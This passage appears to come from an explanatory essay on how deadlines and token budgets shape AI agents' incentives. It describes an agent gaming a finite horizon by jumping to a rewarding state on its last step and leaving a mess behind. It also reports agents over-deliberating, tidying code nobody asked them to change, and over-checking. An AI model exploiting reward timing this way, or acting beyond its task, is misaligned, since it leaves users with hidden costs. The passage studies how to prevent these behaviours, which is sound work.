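In the Last Moment problem, the agent gains 1 by jumping to state B on its final step, just before the penalties in B would begin. Suppose ending in B leaves a mess whose cleanup reduces the total reward by c, and ending in A leaves nothing to clean up. Then g(A) = 0 and g(B) = −c. Jumping with n steps left now earns 2 − n − c, so a jump on the last step earns 1 − c. The agent should still jump at the last moment if c is 0.4, which gains it 0.6, but it should never jump if c is 2.

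The terminal value can also represent a task that continues past the deadline. If each further step in B gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, being in B at the deadline is worth −100. A jump on the last step then earns 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so the agent stays in A. If g(s) equals the value of each state in the infinite-horizon problem, then V₁, V₂ and all the others equal it too, so the best action no longer depends on the time left. Partial-episode bootstrapping does the same thing during learning by using the critic's estimate as the terminal value.

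Hiding the clock would also stop the last-minute jump in all but the shortest episodes. But it would stop the jump even when c is 0.4 and jumping is worthwhile, and it would prevent useful behaviour near a deadline, such as writing up results. A terminal value removes the incentive to misuse the signal without hiding it from the agent.

It is hard to choose g well. If the designer sets c to 2 when the mess is really a loss of only 0.4, the agent gives up a gain of 0.6, and if the designer sets c too low, the agent still leaves the mess. For a coding agent, the designer could base the terminal value on running the full test suite after the agent stops and checking for half-finished edits. The half reward for unsubmitted fixes in *SWE-Master* was a simple version of this. In the assistant example, the designer would penalise the agent for the whole loss of 100 points, and the moderate answer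 would then be the best choice.

A terminal value is part of the reward, so it has to be included during training. A developer using an already trained model can only approximate it with instructions, such as asking the agent to leave its work in a state that someone else can continue from.

### Does a large budget prolong finished work?

An agent with a large budget might keep working after it has finished, just because it has tokens left, but there is little direct evidence of this. The nearest results come from agents that had another reason to keep going. In *AgentTime*, GPT-6 Astra filled spare time because the researchers had asked for a particular running time. Ma and colleagues' agent earned a bonus for using more of its time but didn't always use all of it.

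Settings and instructions other than the budget can also prolong work. Anthropic reports that at higher effort settings, Fable 5 may gather more context and deliberate longer than a routine task needs, and may tidy code that nobody asked it to change. Anthropic also found that instructions to verify results can lead to excessive checking by Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work well without being told to. Neither effect depends on a stated budget, but a developer who raises the budget and the effort setting together, or tells the agent to use its whole allowance, could easily blame the budget for the extra work.

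A direct test would be simple for coding tasks. Researchers could give the same agent the same problems with stated budgets of 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million tokens, keeping everything else fixed, including the effort setting. They would record when the agent's code first passed a set of hidden tests and how many tokens the agent used after that. The agent would sensibly use some of those later tokens to check its work, since it couldn't see the tests. But if later token use rose with the stated budget and the code got no better, the larger budget would be making the agent keep working unnecessarily. Until someone runs such a test, the safest course is to tell the agent what counts as finished and describe the budget as a maximum.
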